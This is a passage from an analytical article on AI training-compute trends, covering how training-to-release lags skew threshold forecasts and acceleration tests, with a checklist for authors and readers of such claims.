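| 10²⁹ FLOP at 4x | May 2029 | Feb 2029 | Aug 2028 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP at 5x | Oct 2028 | Jul 2028 | Jan 2028 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP at 6x | Jun 2028 | Mar 2028 | Sep 2027 |

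At 5x per year and a nine-month lag, a developer would have finished the first model of 10²⁸ FLOP by December 2026, five months before its release. The six months between the two lags matter as much as the difference between 4x and 6x growth for the lower level. The growth rate matters more for the higher level, because its effect increases with the length of the forecast while the lag stays the same.

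The forecast also depends on the starting model. A line growing 5x per year from GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, reaches 10²⁸ in November 2026 instead of May 2027. Grok 4 is below that line because compute grew only about 4.2x per year between the two models. When a forecast starts from a single model, that model's distance from the trend shifts the result, so a fitted line is a better basis.

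Predictions of when a model will reach a compute threshold can be wrong by about a year. Extending GPT-4's compute at 5x per year from its release predicts a model of 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2024, but the first in Epoch AI's list, Grok 3, was released almost a year later, on 17 February 2025. Using training end dates would not have reduced the error. The prediction would then be August 2023, about 13 months before GPT-4.5 probably finished training in September 2024. GPT-4.5 may have crossed the threshold before Grok 3, although it was released ten days later.

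### Testing a claimed acceleration

Analysts often test for an acceleration by comparing how well one line and two lines fit the data. Jaffe and Sherburn used a Chow test, which checks whether splitting the data at some date improves the fit by more than chance would. For their measure of how efficiently models choose experiments, one line explained 82% of the variation and two lines explained 96%. The best-fitting break was on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. Because Jaffe and Sherburn date models by general availability, the test alone cannot separate faster progress from shorter lags between training and release.

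The next step is the earlier calculation of how far lags would have to fall, which showed that shorter lags could not plausibly explain this break. If a slope becomes steeper by a share s (0.9 for a 90% acceleration), the formula reduces to

required fall in lag = s × months since the break.

Shorter lags between training and release cannot fully explain an apparent acceleration if the lag would have had to fall by more than its length when the acceleration began. Epoch AI reports a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index from April 2024, and its data include Gemini 3 Pro, released 19 months later. To explain that acceleration, lags would have had to fall by 17 months, which is implausible. For METR's time horizons, Epoch reports a 40% acceleration from October 2024. Over the 13 months to November 2025, lags would have had to fall by only about five months to explain it. If lags were six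 months or more in 2024, release dates alone can't rule out shorter lags as the explanation.

Shorter lags would also steepen the trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's second measure of the same models, their performance with a fixed amount of computing time. That measure doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant break (p = 0.12). This is evidence against shorter lags as the cause of the other break, but it is weak because noise could hide a change.

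The analyst can also add random lags when testing which curve predicts best. Epoch AI compared its eight types of curve by fitting each to early data, predicting later results, then adding another observation and repeating. It scored the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Epoch then repeated the comparison with some observations dropped to see whether the ranking changed, and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Redrawing the training end dates with random lags in each trial would show how often an accelerating curve still wins. Many lags are about as long as the six-month prediction window, so the choice of dates could affect the result.

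Short segments need particular caution. In its 2024 analysis of compute, Epoch AI considered only breaks that left at least ten models on each side. Among notable models, the best-fitting change in slope was in December 2018, but the interval for its date ran from November 2013 to October 2023, which is too wide for any plausible correction to release dates to settle the break. An accelerating trend fit the data better than a simple line in only 42% of the resamples.

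Series that don't depend on model releases are useful for comparison. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in spending on compute at 4x per year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies buy has grown by 1.49x per year, so the growth in spending corresponds very roughly to compute growth of 6x per year for Anthropic and 4.5x for OpenAI. Those rates are close to the frontier trend, but the spending also pays for experiments and for serving users.

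If training compute by release date appears to slow while developers' spending does not, the lag between training and release may have grown, or developers may be using a smaller share of their chips for the largest run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use, including for research, training and serving models. A slowdown in both capacity and training compute would be better evidence of a real change, although a large share of the chips could be serving users.

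### Checklist

Authors of a compute trend should:

- name the event on the horizontal axis, and mark any model with a date for a different event;
- give the download date, the filter, the number of models and every exclusion, with results both with and without the excluded models;
- use the same kind of date for both ends of any comparison;
- publish the earliest and latest possible training end dates where evidence exists;
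- report the release-date growth rate first, then the spread from assumed lags, separately from the uncertainty in compute;
- repeat the fit without the last 12 months;
- say whether a forecast date is for a release or for the end of training, and give the assumed lag.

Readers can check a published claim with a few questions:

- Is the claim about training, spending or public access, and does the date match?
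- How many models and years are on each side of a supposed break?
- Does the result depend on one model or on the last year?
- How many months would lags have to change to produce the same result, and is that plausible?
- Do spending or chip data, which don't depend on release dates, show the same change?
- Do the charts that seem to confirm each other use the same database?
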